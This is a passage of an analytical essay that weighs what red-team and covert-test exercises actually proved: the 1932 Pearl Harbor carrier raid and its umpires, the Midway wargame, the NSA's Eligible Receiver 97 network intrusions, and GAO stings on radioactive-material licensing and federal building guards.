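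American Heritage also claims that the umpires' final report left out the Sunday raid. It quotes the report's conclusion that carriers attacking Oahu against strong air defences would probably put themselves in danger and lose many planes. Yarnell wrote something similar, so even if the quotation is exact, it does not show that the umpires suppressed his view. He thought an enemy would be more sensible to base its aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He doubted that any nation would ever have enough carriers to justify risking them against shore defences when it had other means.

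### How the umpires decided

Yarnell understood why he and the umpires disagreed. He wrote that a peacetime manoeuvre demonstrates time, movement and endurance, but not damage to targets. An umpire judging a new weapon has only target practice and tests to go on, rather than a long record of results in war. The exercise had shown that carriers could reach Oahu and launch at dawn in bad weather, but what would have happened after the planes arrived was a matter of opinion.

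Bombing accuracy was one of the unknowns. The squadron that attacked the ammunition depot dropped 45 bombs from 7,000 feet and counted the 16 that fell within 300 feet of the target as hits. Someone then had to judge how much damage a 500-pound bomb would do at that distance. Yarnell was confident that 58 much smaller bombs, together with machine-gun fire, would have made Ford Island useless as a base for servicing aircraft. An officer with less faith in aircraft could have expected the same attack to burn only a few hangars.

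The umpires knew just as little about anti-aircraft fire. An undated edition of *Regulations, Maneuver Rules, and Umpire Instructions for Joint Army and Navy Exercises* requires umpires to judge aircraft losses over shore batteries by the rules of the Coast Artillery, the Army branch that manned the guns. Its paragraph numbers differ from those the Joint Board cited for 1932, so the wording may have differed too. If a similar rule was in force that year, the gunners' own branch had already written the rules for judging those losses, and nobody at Pearl Harbor needed to persuade the umpires.

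Yarnell called the damage from anti-aircraft batteries "unduly severe", and one entry in his table appears to support him. A squadron of twelve scouting planes reported meeting neither guns nor enemy aircraft over Schofield Barracks but still lost three planes on paper. The assessed losses may have been unfair, though pilots could easily have missed a gun crew simulating fire at daybreak.

Rulings on the submarine attacks look no more consistent. At 7:25 S-42 signalled that it had fired two torpedoes at Saratoga from 2,500 yards, and the umpire assessed 19 percent damage. Less than an hour later it signalled that it had fired four at Lexington from only 1,800 yards, and the umpire ruled no damage. There may have been a good reason, such as the angle of the shot, but Yarnell gives none. The first ruling also affected the later raids, because it reduced the number of planes Saratoga could operate.

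It is also hard to say whether a real enemy's carriers would have evaded the defenders for longer, because the exercise had two artificial conditions with opposite effects, and nobody measured either effect. Safety rules made Yarnell launch much closer to the island than he would have in wartime, which made his ships easier to catch. But the defenders were searching without the Navy's patrol seaplanes.

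Not all the umpires were aligned with the defenders. One officer from each service acted as joint chief umpire, and *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, 1931) gave the Navy's post to the commander in chief of the US Fleet, Admiral Frank Schofield. He had also helped to shape the rules by producing 34 pages of umpire instructions the previous October (Schofield, *U.S. Fleet*, 1931). The umpires aboard the attacking ships were naval officers selected by Blue's own commander, so one of them probably decided that the torpedoes had hit Saratoga.

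Yarnell was no more neutral than the umpires. He based his estimates on the World War, on target practice and tests, and on beliefs he and his colleagues had formed from daily work with aircraft. He concluded that in a real war Blue would have come through the three raids with both carriers, which amounts to disregarding the bomb on Saratoga's deck. He may have been right about the bombs and the guns, but the exercise could not prove it. With so little data, the umpires' rules and Yarnell's estimates both depended heavily on their writers' existing beliefs about air power.

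### Was the lesson ignored?

The Navy kept practising carrier raids. In Fleet Problem XIX, its main exercise of 1938, planes from Saratoga made another surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The Navy had also practised fighting carrier against carrier. Naval Aviation News describes a Caribbean exercise with Saratoga and an older carrier, Langley, on one side and Lexington on the other. It also shows the newer monoplanes that flew from carriers in the fleet's exercises of the late 1930s.

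Commanders in Hawaii also knew that a surprise attack was possible. On 31 March 1941 the heads of the two services' air forces there signed the Naval Base Defense Air Force and Hawaiian Air Force's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They noted that Japan, which they called Orange, had never declared war before starting hostilities. They warned that a sudden raid on the ships and naval installations at Oahu might prevent effective American action in the western Pacific for a long time. Their warning may not have come from the 1932 exercise, but it makes it hard to believe that the services had forgotten the danger. Knowing of the danger did not mean that they had enough search planes in 1941 or used them well.

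American Heritage is more convincing when it says that the Navy began building 12 battleships and only one carrier between 1936 and 1940. Yarnell had written that the exercise showed a serious lack of carriers, and those figures suggest that few people in charge of the budget shared his priorities. But he wanted carriers mainly for work with the fleet, such as supporting landings and supplying planes to the battleships. He also asked for more light warships to escort a raiding force, and for the fleet to hold back the aircraft it would need for a later landing. Reilly writes that senior admirals did conclude from the exercise that the next war would require more carriers and aircraft, with ships to protect them.

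The Army learned other lessons. Major General Malin Craig, who commanded Blue's troops, complained about the lack of air support on the beaches and concluded that a landing needed control of the air. He became the Army's chief of staff later in the decade. Reilly notes that the Army's 1944 manual on landings listed air supremacy as the first requirement.

American Heritage also claims that Japanese observers reported on Yarnell's raid and that their navy grasped its importance at once. As evidence, the article quotes a 1936 Japanese study that recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor, but the quoted passage does not mention Yarnell. Japanese officers could have reached the same idea on their own, especially since, as the article points out, they had begun their war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack on a fleet in port.

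### The Japanese wargame before Midway

The other standard example of umpires overruling an inconvenient result is Japanese. In early May 1942, a month before the battle of Midway, officers of the Japanese fleet gamed the coming operation aboard the battleship Yamato. When land-based American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, an umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits, sinking the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three. Akagi survived with slight damage and Kaga remained sunk, but Kaga reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered later operations in the South Pacific.

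This story has a much better source than the tale of Yarnell's reversed victory. Okumiya told it in *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which he wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval airman who was aboard Akagi at the battle. Okumiya was present at the game, and he names the man who changed his ruling. But the book was first published in Japan in 1951, when the battle's outcome was known and both men had reason to blame overconfident superiors. Historians have since shown that its account of the battle is unreliable in places, particularly on how close the Japanese carriers were to launching an attack when American bombs hit them. The story of the game is credible, but it rests mainly on one participant's memory.

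In the real battle Japan lost all four carriers of its striking force, and according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Admiral Yamamoto abandoned the operation as a result. The dice rolls were not an accurate forecast of these losses, because the game simulated an attack by planes based on Midway, and dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. The island's planes did not hit a single Japanese carrier, so Ugaki's three hits were closer to the real result of their attack than Okumiya's nine.

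Ugaki could have defended reducing the number of hits by saying that bombers rarely hit moving ships, and he may have brought Kaga back just so the officers could practise the next operation. Returning Kaga to play left the earlier loss in any record of the game, but reducing the hits changed the result itself, much as control's official count of four sunk ships did in 2002. Nothing in Okumiya's account suggests that Ugaki asked the staff to work out what they would do if he was wrong and the fleet lost two carriers.

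## What did the 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise prove about Pentagon networks?

The umpires of 1932 had to guess what most of the bombs would have done, but testers who attack a computer network can avoid some of that guesswork by actually breaking in. In June 1997 a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code security, broke into Pentagon networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97.

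The red team proved that a few dozen skilled people with freely available software could enter and disrupt important military networks, and that the defenders could rarely find them. Officials also said the team could have blacked out American cities, but nobody tried that on a live system, and the published evidence for the claim is thin.

### Who knew, and what the rules allowed

The exercise ran from 9 to 13 June. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directs the Eligible Receiver series, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified slides. The 1997 exercise was the first large one to test how the department would respond to an attack on its information systems. Five military commands took part, along with the FBI, the CIA and the State and Justice Departments.

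Most participants had no advance notice, according to Sobczak's *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (2015). But the test was only partly covert. A staff paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation for Exercise Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997), set up a team to monitor events around the clock from 10 a.m. on the first day. Its members knew they were in an exercise, even if the people running computers in Hawaii did not. That probably made them more alert, but it may also have made them less willing to take drastic steps, such as cutting a headquarters off from the internet.

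Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, described the red team's limits at a 1998 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *Cyber Attack*. The team used publicly available information and tools and stayed within American law. It could not use the agency's classified software. It was also forbidden to shut off any electricity, but had to convince the referees that it knew how.

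Officials gave different figures for the size of the team. Minihan said it had fewer than 30 people, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said 30 to 35. In *Computer hackers could disable military*, a newspaper story based largely on unnamed officials, Gertz (1998) reported that the team had 50 to 75 people and had prepared for months. Even 75 people is far fewer than a foreign military could assign to such an attack.

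### What the red team reached

The Defense Department's slides label the attack on civilian infrastructure "Simulated" and the attack on military systems "Actual". In the actual attack, the red team broke into many computers. Its plan prioritized six targets: the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's main operations room; the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations Commands; and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the forces. The listed methods included blocking services, changing and removing data, and interrupting e-mail and telephones.

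The exercise plan does not show the results, but a second set of slides, the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, gives some evidence of them. Staff prepared the slides in early July 1997, and censors have since removed much of the content. The remaining pages list technical briefings or assistance visits to all six priority targets between 23 June and 3 July, which suggests that the red team had found weaknesses at each of them. Technicians were also still restoring systems about three weeks after the exercise, which would not have been necessary if the attacks had only been simulated. Sobczak writes that the restoration took months, but the slides do not confirm this. Their target date of 1 August was for the NSA to finish listing the vulnerabilities it had found, not for the restoration.

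Many of the break-ins seem to have been easy. SC Magazine, summarising Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, reports that the red team entered the National Military Command Center on the first day and that many systems had simple passwords or none. One official in Gertz's story found that many military computers used "password" as the password.

The networks in Gertz's account were unclassified, but the military used its unclassified network for transport, pay, medical and personnel records, supplies and much of its official e-mail. Disrupting these networks could delay a deployment, though it would not necessarily stop a commander from sending orders over a classified system.

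The defenders did badly. FBI agents joined the search for the intruders, but Gertz reports that they and the Pentagon uncovered only one of several NSA groups. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, later said that the blue team was on the run by the third day, according to *Eligible Receiver 97*, a study of the declassified papers (Martelle, 2018). Abernethy also said that his side had done only about 30 percent of what it could have, a claim nobody outside the team can check.

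The Defense Department concluded that it could do little to detect or assess an attack and had no system for coordinating its defence. Staffing was part of the problem. The exercise's final report, posted in the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021), describes a conflict between a shrinking technical staff and a growing information battlefield.

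Officers also struggled to decide who should respond. A series of break-ins might be crimes, and so a matter for the police, or the start of a war. Major General Michael Byron, who worked in the Joint Staff's planning and policy directorate, noted in *Observation Report* how hard it was to tell the two apart. He also criticised the exercise itself. Its organisers had designed it around intelligence gathering and tactical responses, and their scripted events gave his directorate nothing to do. When his officers tried to explain what a strategic attack by a foreign state would mean for policy, others dismissed this as irrelevant to the exercise.

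This weakens one of the department's main findings, that the national decision-making process was too slow for the attacks. The staffs did have trouble working together, but the organisers had largely left out some of the people who would have advised on the decisions in a real crisis, so the script may have caused part of the trouble.

### What happened only on paper

In the scenario, North Korea and Iran wanted the United States to lift its sanctions, and the attacks on power and telephones came first. The Defense Department's map marks nine places where the attackers would hit the power supply and the 911 emergency line. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes this phase as a tabletop game that supplied some of the events for the live exercise.

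The red team supposedly got into the power system through SCADA, the computer systems utilities use to monitor and control equipment remotely. The slides describe the attack as simulated but "based on assessment of actual vulnerability". Gertz blurred this distinction by reporting that the team had gained access to the systems controlling the grid for the entire country, although an official he quoted said that nobody had actually run the attacks against the infrastructure. The referees had examined the planned attacks and the structure of the grid's controls, and agreed that the attacks would have worked.

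The referees may have been right, but they were judging a new weapon, as the umpires of 1932 had been. As late as 2015, Sobczak called a catastrophic online attack on the American grid unprecedented.

The scenario also had a physical side, which became public only in 2018. In it, North Korean commandos hijacked a ship, the *National Pride*, and attackers struck two satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages. Martelle says role-players acted out the hijacking in the real world, but in his own list of documents he describes the events in the same briefing as "entirely fictional". If role-players did act it out, they gave the crisis team something realistic to respond to, but they did not show that North Korea could seize a ship or that stolen data would have helped it do so.

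The public claims about the exercise therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it rests on | How far the exercise showed it |
|---|---|---|
| A small team with public tools could break into important military networks | Live break-ins | Demonstrated |
| The defenders could detect and trace few of the intruders | Live break-ins and a real search | Demonstrated, though the count of groups found comes from unnamed officials |
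| The government responded too slowly | Real staffs reacting to a mixture of live and invented events | Partly demonstrated |
| Pacific Command would have lost command and control for two weeks | An official's estimate of what the live attacks would have led to | Not demonstrated |
| Hackers could black out American cities or overload the 911 system | Assessed weaknesses and, for the power grid, the referees' judgement | Assumed |
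| Hackers and commandos could combine their attacks | Invented events | Assumed |

The claim about Pacific Command is a good example of how people exaggerated the results as they retold them. The official who made it to Gertz said the exercise lasted two weeks, but the Defense Department's dates cover only five days. He may have been counting earlier work by the red team. He was also estimating what would have happened to the command, which did not actually stop functioning.

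### Why the handicap makes the military result stronger

Artificial conditions helped both sides in Millennium Challenge, but most of the known rules of Eligible Receiver hindered the attackers. A foreign state could have used secret software, bribed an administrator or spent a year inside the networks. The red team did none of this and still got in, so the limits on it cannot explain its success. Minihan likewise told the senators that the exercise was not a full-scale, state-of-the-art campaign. The same reasoning applies when Pentagon cyber red teams succeed today, because they still work under limits.

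The red team also had some advantages. Its members came from one of the world's most capable electronic spying agencies, could not forget what they knew about how the American military worked, and did not have to fear prison or retaliation. The result is therefore better evidence of what a competent foreign service could do than of what any thirty hackers could do. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, missed this difference when he said the exercise had shown that "a handful of people can wreak major havoc".

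The handicap argument also applies only to things the red team did. Getting into a logistics computer with ordinary tools makes it more likely that a better-equipped attacker could get in too. But the ban on cutting off the power is not evidence that the team could have done it, because the ban prevented a test.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the exercise's result was a fluke. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the same hearing that a Defense Department organisation had carried out 38,000 test attacks on the department's systems in 1995. It succeeded in 65 percent of them, and 63 percent of the attacks went undetected. Tenet did not describe how the testers chose their targets, so the percentages may not hold for the whole department, but they are consistent with what the NSA's team found two years later.

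### The sceptics' case

George Smith disputed the official account in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, autumn 1998). He argued that the government's evidence for a devastating computer attack was sketchy, and that many of the people raising the alarm would profit from the spending to prevent one.

Smith's strongest criticism was of the attack on the 911 system. By his account, the NSA's planners imagined sending an e-mail to as many people as possible, claiming that 911 had failed. They assumed that everyone who read it would panic, dial 911 and overload the system. Smith objected that people would expect to hear such news on television, that internet users already knew about hoaxes, and that many of the people who relied most on 911 had no e-mail.

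These objections show that the planners relied on a large, untested assumption about human behaviour, but not that the attack would have failed. Enough people calling at the same moment would overload the telephone system, and a television report about the e-mail might have led more people to call. The Defense Department's slides do not settle the matter, because they only list overloaded telephones as part of the simulated attack.

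Smith complained that the Pentagon refused to offer any proof of its power grid claim beyond its own word. In a speech that July, Hamre had said of the red team that "we made them prove that they knew how to do it", but the proof stayed secret. The documents released since then support Smith. They identify the route into the power system and trace the red team's knowledge to public sources, but they do not contain the assessment on which the claim depends. The list of participants includes only government bodies, and according to Sobczak the utilities did not take part. The people who ran the grid therefore had no chance during the exercise to point out a manual override or a mistaken assumption.

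Smith was also right to warn about official numbers. At the June hearing, Tenet told the senators that there had been 250,000 attacks on the department's systems in 1995. As Smith explained, the department had received reports of about 500 incidents, guessed that these were only 0.2 percent of all intrusions, and multiplied by 500.

Smith went too far when he extended his doubts to the claims from Eligible Receiver in general. He hardly discussed the live break-ins, although Minihan had described them in public a few months earlier. Smith argued that outsiders could not alter a military database convincingly without an insider's help, because they would not know enough about the system. The red team's methods included changing data, but the slides do not show whether anyone believed the false entries, so they do not settle whether he was right about deception. His argument does not apply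 to blocking e-mail or deleting files, which can do harm without fooling anyone.

He wanted the military to spend less time on frightening scenarios and more on basic computer security. This was close to the Pentagon's own findings, which included poor security practices among the causes of its failure. A scholar whom Sobczak quotes called Eligible Receiver "a myth that functions even without proof", which is a fair description of the blackout story but not of the break-ins.

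### Solar Sunrise

Officials could soon compare the exercise with a real attack, which they called Solar Sunrise. From 1 to 26 February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. They planted a program to gather data, including passwords, and later returned to collect it. American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Persian Gulf, and part of the trail led through the United Arab Emirates, so officials feared that a foreign state was preparing a larger attack.

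On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police arrested a suspected accomplice in March. Tenet said the intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems but no classified ones, and the Department of Defense found no damaging use of the systems or the data.

The department still concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. Its slides list five problems: unresolved legal questions, a lack of warning, weak detection of intruders, poor organisation, and difficulty in identifying the attackers and their purpose. None of these concerns power or telephones, so the incident supported only the part of the exercise that the red team had actually carried out.

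This was valuable confirmation because the attackers were not testers and no control staff could have helped them. They also got in through a known flaw, eight months after the exercise had exposed the department's poor security. Smith saw only another nuisance by teenagers and quoted a computer scientist who called the boys "ankle-biters". Their youth made the threat of war look exaggerated, but it also showed how little skill an intruder needed. Minihan told the senators that the flaws were relatively easy to fix. Identifying the attackers was harder, and for more than three weeks the Pentagon could not rule out an attack by a foreign state.

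### Did the exercise lead to Cyber Command?

Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver led directly to the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command, which directs American military operations in computer networks. There is good evidence for the first step. In 1997 a small cell in the Joint Staff handled major computer incidents. In December 1998 the Defence Department created a joint task force to defend its networks, under General John Campbell, who reported to the deputy defence secretary.

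But Solar Sunrise came between the exercise and the creation of the task force. The readable parts of the July 1997 slides contain only a question about what organisational changes the department needed. The slides written after Solar Sunrise include a recommendation for a standing response team, and the task force followed within the year. The exercise had shown a weakness that a real intrusion then made hard to ignore, and both were probably needed for the task force to be created.

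The exercise also influenced a presidential commission that was already studying threats to power, telephones and other essential services. Officials briefed the commission on 26 June 1997, less than two weeks after the exercise ended. Through this briefing, the simulated half of the exercise could affect national policy alongside the tested half. Tenet later credited the commission and a National Security Council working group with the recommendations that produced a new centre for protecting infrastructure at the Justice Department.

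The exercise's link to Cyber Command is much looser. Eligible Receiver helped to create the task force, but many later decisions lay between that first organisation and Cyber Command. The task force moved under Strategic Command and changed its name and duties twice before the department combined it with other units to form Cyber Command, more than a decade after the exercise. Campbell and the red team's leaders, who have pressed for the release of the papers, have an understandable interest in the exercise's reputation. Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, told Sobczak that he recalled a flurry of activity after the exercise, but that the military soon turned to other priorities and two conventional wars.

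## What did congressional investigators show by smuggling radioactive material and bomb parts?

In Eligible Receiver, the Pentagon tested its own networks and controlled what the public learned about the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates federal agencies for Congress, and it tests them without warning. Since 2005 its investigators have driven radioactive material across two borders, obtained licences for fake companies, bought radioactive material with forged papers and carried bomb parts into federal buildings.

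Each success proved that a gap existed, and several of the failed attempts showed which checks worked. The tests cannot show how likely a real attacker is to succeed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of radioactive material, has argued from the start that GAO exaggerated the danger.

### Why it matters who runs the test

Members of Congress asked for all of this work. The agencies being tested did not choose the date, the target or the rules, and they had no control staff to warn the defenders or restart the exercise. Customs officials learned of the border crossings a week later. GAO then reported to legislators who could hold hearings, so an agency could not hide a bad result.

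GAO still had a stake in the outcome, because a successful deception would support its earlier work. It had criticised the licensing of radioactive material in 2003, and it ran the 2007 test to find out whether the NRC had done enough in response. To its credit, GAO also published its failed attempts. Outsiders cannot check every detail, because the public reports leave out information that could help a criminal.

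### The border crossings

On 14 December 2005, two teams of investigators drove into the United States simultaneously, one from Canada and one from Mexico. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2006), the radiation detectors went off at both crossings. Inspectors pulled the cars aside, confirmed with handheld instruments that the cargo was radioactive, and asked about it. The investigators showed them a counterfeit NRC document and a counterfeit shipping bill from an invented company. The inspectors did not question the papers and let both cars through.

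"Smuggling" is slightly misleading, because both teams admitted under questioning that they had radioactive sources in their cars. The inspectors had to decide whether the licence was real, and they seem to have had no good way of finding out. Customs officials agreed only after the test to work with the NRC on a method of verifying licences. More detectors would not have fixed this weakness, since detection had worked.

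Customs changed its procedures to fix the problem, but GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recounts that GAO found in 2008 and again in 2018 that Customs had not carried out the changes properly. Customs then revised its procedures again. GAO tried to test the new version during its next investigation but gave up, partly because it could not be sure that a vetted shipper would keep control of the material throughout.

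### Licences for invented companies

The NRC issues some licences directly, and states that have agreed to use compatible rules issue the rest. For the next test, in February 2007, investigators sent nearly identical licence applications to the NRC and to one of these states, each in the name of a company that existed only on paper.

The NRC mailed the investigators a genuine licence after four weeks. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* that the NRC had given its examiners 12 screening checks, including an internet search and a possible visit to the applicant, but that examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion. The state examiner told the investigators that she would inspect their premises before issuing a licence, which was the state's standard practice. They had no premises, so they withdrew their application.

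The same story worked on the regulator that did not visit but failed with the one that insisted on visiting. This comes close to isolating the visit as the check that mattered, though it was not a controlled experiment because each regulator received only one application.

The investigators also altered the NRC's licence so that it appeared to allow larger purchases. Two suppliers accepted it and agreed to sell. The investigators bought nothing, partly because they had nowhere safe to store the material.

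The NRC suspended this kind of licensing when it heard the result and issued interim guidance within two weeks. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan told reporters, "We've fixed the problem" (Los Angeles Times, *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*). Regulators would now visit new applicants or make them come in for an interview. That December the NRC also began to require fingerprints and criminal background checks for people with access to certain materials, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008).

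GAO later tested whether the fix had worked. In the test described in *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies, rented a space for each and left the spaces empty. They applied for licences from two states and the NRC. An official visited each site, and two of the visits led to refusals. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances and granted the licence. The investigators altered the licence, as their colleagues had in 2007, and again obtained commitments to sell them radioactive material.

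GAO did not name the states, but the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, did. North Dakota and an NRC regional office dealing with the Michigan application refused, while Texas granted the licence. This was unexpected given the NRC's own reviews. The NRC had placed North Dakota's programme under heightened oversight in 2011 and rated the Texas programme adequate in 2014. One application is not enough to show that Texas was generally worse, but it does show that a regulator can pass a review of its procedures while an inspector in the field ignores them.

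In Texas, an inspector could also approve a company on the spot without a second review. The state ended that practice, fired two managers and made supervisors review every licence. The NRC revoked the licence, told the sellers to cancel the orders, and wrote to all 37 states that issued licences on its behalf. It also gave regulators extra training on visits to applicants.

### Purchases with forged papers

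For the 2022 report, investigators forged licences instead of applying for real ones. Two American sellers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped the material. GAO photographed the deliveries in November 2021 and March 2022. The investigators refused each shipment on arrival, so the material never left the control of the seller or shipper.

The investigators did not try to buy the more dangerous amounts, for which sellers must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an NRC database. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about how well this stricter check works.

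A third attempt, which GAO describes in an appendix, provides some indirect evidence. A foreign seller contacted the state regulator to verify the forged licence, although no American rule required it to and it could only lose the sale by checking. The state recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. This was the only time a seller made the check that GAO had asked the NRC to require in 2016.

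### What the NRC has and has not changed

The NRC has acted fastest on matters it could settle through guidance and training. In 2019 it revised its instructions to require regulators to visit every unknown applicant and ask about security. GAO later accepted that this had adequately addressed one of its three 2016 recommendations.

Changes that put new duties on sellers have gone much more slowly. After the 2007 test, NRC staff proposed a national system to track this class of material, at an estimated cost of $11 million to $14 million over ten years. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the industry and regulators in 24 states opposed it. The proposal failed in June 2009, when the commissioners split two to two. In 2017 the staff advised against both tracking and mandatory checks by sellers.

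The commissioners changed course in December 2021 and ordered work on a rule requiring sellers to verify licences. The draft rule failed in March 2024 on another two-to-two tie. GAO still lists both of its 2022 recommendations as open and records no further action on verification as of March 2026. The NRC has also postponed work on features that would make licences harder to forge, and now expects to finish it in the first quarter of 2027.

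### How dangerous was the material?

The investigators were showing how someone might obtain material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. In 2006 GAO said its two teams had carried enough material for two such bombs. NRC officials replied that their threshold for concern was much higher. After the 2007 test, the NRC (2007) compared the radiation from such a bomb to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach.

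The dispute is partly about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation soon after an attack. By that measure, most dirty bombs would do little harm. GAO largely agrees, writing in 2006 that such a bomb would typically not contain enough radiation to kill people and calling it a weapon of mass disruption. But GAO wants the NRC to also consider deaths during an evacuation and the cost of closing and cleaning up a contaminated area. It estimates that a bomb made with the class of material it bought could cause hundreds of evacuation deaths and billions of dollars in damage.

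GAO's best real example of the cost is an accident at the University of Washington in May 2019, when a small release of radioactive material led to $156 million in cleanup and other expenses. The accident supports the claim about financial cost because it was this expensive even without an attack, but it isn't evidence for the estimate of evacuation deaths.

In its reply to the 2022 report, the NRC objected more broadly that GAO had looked mainly at the damage an attack could cause. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what attackers can do. The NRC also pointed to the work of other agencies, such as the FBI, and to the burden of new controls on legitimate users. Its spokesman told Physics Today (*Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials*, 2022) that immediate extra requirements could disrupt important medical, academic and industrial work.

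GAO did offer some evidence of a threat. Since 1990 the NRC had recorded 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material. In one case, a technician in Arizona stole devices from his workplace in 2019 and, according to a court filing, meant to release their contents at a shopping mall. But a licence check on buyers would not have stopped him, because he already had access as an employee.

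The NRC is right that a successful purchase does not measure the risk of an attack. The buyer would still have to build a device and use it without being caught, and GAO tested neither step. But this is a better argument against an emergency order than against making sellers verify these licences, which the NRC agreed in 2022 they should do. The NRC told GAO that it had the power to immediately require sellers to verify licences by phone, but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. It preferred to wait for a rule, which its commissioners then failed to approve.

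### Bomb parts in federal buildings

GAO also tests guards at airports and government offices. In April and May 2009, investigators tried to carry concealed bomb components into ten large federal buildings in four cities. They succeeded at all ten, assembled the device inside, and walked around several floors with it in a briefcase.

The count comes from *Homeland Security* (Goldstein, 2009), a GAO director's testimony about the Federal Protective Service, which hires contract guards for federal buildings. The investigators were not stopped at any of the ten buildings, but two of the buildings, both leased, had no guards at the entrance when they arrived, so only eight of the cases are evidence of how guards perform.

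At three buildings, the investigators saw that the guard was not watching the X-ray screen as some of the parts went through. At another point, a guard questioned an item but let it pass. The machines may have produced usable images in these cases, but GAO does not report what the images showed, so it is hard to tell how much the equipment and the guards each contributed to the failures.

GAO's review of the guard service makes it unlikely that the investigators were just lucky. In one region, the service had not given its 1,500 guards the required X-ray and metal-detector training since 2004. Of 663 guards whose files GAO examined, 62 percent had at least one expired certification, although many of the expired certifications, such as first aid, had little to do with spotting a bomb.

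The investigators had made the device safe, so they did not carry a working bomb into any building. GAO's claim that a real one could cause severe damage rests on separate tests at a national laboratory. The guard service did not comment on the testimony. It authorised overtime so inspectors could check on guards at night and at weekends, and it ordered more tests of its own.

Those tests had gone badly before. In 2008 the service's agents brought a box containing a fake bomb into a building and then lost track of it. A guard took the box to the mail room, opened it and panicked. Officials in that region responded by cancelling the testing programme.

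### Why a few successes cannot give a failure rate

One successful attempt to get past a control is enough to disprove the claim that it always works. The NRC mailed a licence to an invented company, so its screening did not always keep such companies out. That conclusion holds even though GAO applied only once and picked the case for convenience.

To estimate a failure rate, GAO would need a list of all the places or transactions it cared about, a random selection from that list, and enough attempts using the same method. It had none of these in the nuclear tests. It chose the two states in 2007 because they were close to Washington, and the border test covered two of 154 land crossings. Goldstein told the Senate that GAO had picked the ten buildings by judgement and that the results were "not generalizable".

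The smallest tests had too few attempts to give a precise failure rate, even if GAO had chosen its cases at random. The ranges below are calculated with a standard exact formula, on the generous assumption that it did and that each attempt was independent. Each is a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true failure rates that would fit the count.

| Test | Attempts that got through | Failure rates that would fit |
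|---|---|---|
| Border crossings, 2005 | 2 of 2 | 16 to 100 percent |
| Licence applications, 2007 | 1 of 2 | 1 to 99 percent |
| Licence applications, reported in 2016 | 1 of 3 | 1 to 91 percent |
| Purchases from American sellers, reported in 2022 | 2 of 2 | 16 to 100 percent |
| Federal buildings with guards at the entrance, 2009 | 8 of 8 | 63 to 100 percent |
| Prohibited items carried past guards, 2024 | 13 of 27 | 29 to 68 percent |

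If guards miss the parts with probability p on each attempt, they will miss them eight times in a row with probability p⁸. When p is 0.63, that is about 2.5 percent, the usual cut-off for the lower end of such a range. So eight successes out of eight would be surprising if guards normally caught half of all such attempts, but not if they caught a quarter.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. GAO's headline finding in 2022 was two purchases from two American sellers. Including the foreign seller who checked the licence makes it two out of three. Both counts are accurate, but they measure slightly different things, because the foreign seller did more than American rules required.

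What each result can prove also depends on how hard the investigators tried. Ned Woodward, who led the operation reported in 2016, told the Center for Public Integrity, "I wouldn't call what we did very sophisticated." His team had deliberately made the empty offices look wrong. Texas still granted a licence, and the lack of effort made that finding more damaging, much as the limits on the NSA's team strengthened the result of Eligible Receiver. The two refusals show that a visit can expose a careless fraud, but they are weaker evidence because a patient criminal might have furnished the office.

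Unlike a criminal, the investigators could withdraw an application and go home, or explain themselves when the FBI called. A real buyer would risk arrest at every step, which might keep some from trying. This kind of test can show what happens once someone tries, but it cannot measure how many people that risk deters.

The 2024 tests of federal buildings come closer to measuring a detection rate. Investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife past the guards, and GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that the guards detected the item in 14 of 27 tests. GAO again selected the buildings, and it ran the 27 tests at only 14 of them, so some of the results may reflect the same guards or supervisor. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

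GAO found these results consistent with the guard service's own covert tests, which makes it more believable that guards were missing about half of such items. In 53 tests the service ran after the 2009 scandal, some guards missed guns, knives or other prohibited items more than half the time. These figures don't show that guards improved after 2009, when investigators got past them every time, because the later tests used different items.

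In September 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require the guard service to standardise how it collects and analyses covert-test results, according to Government Executive (2025). With consistent records, the service could compare results across regions and years, if it also chose its test sites fairly.

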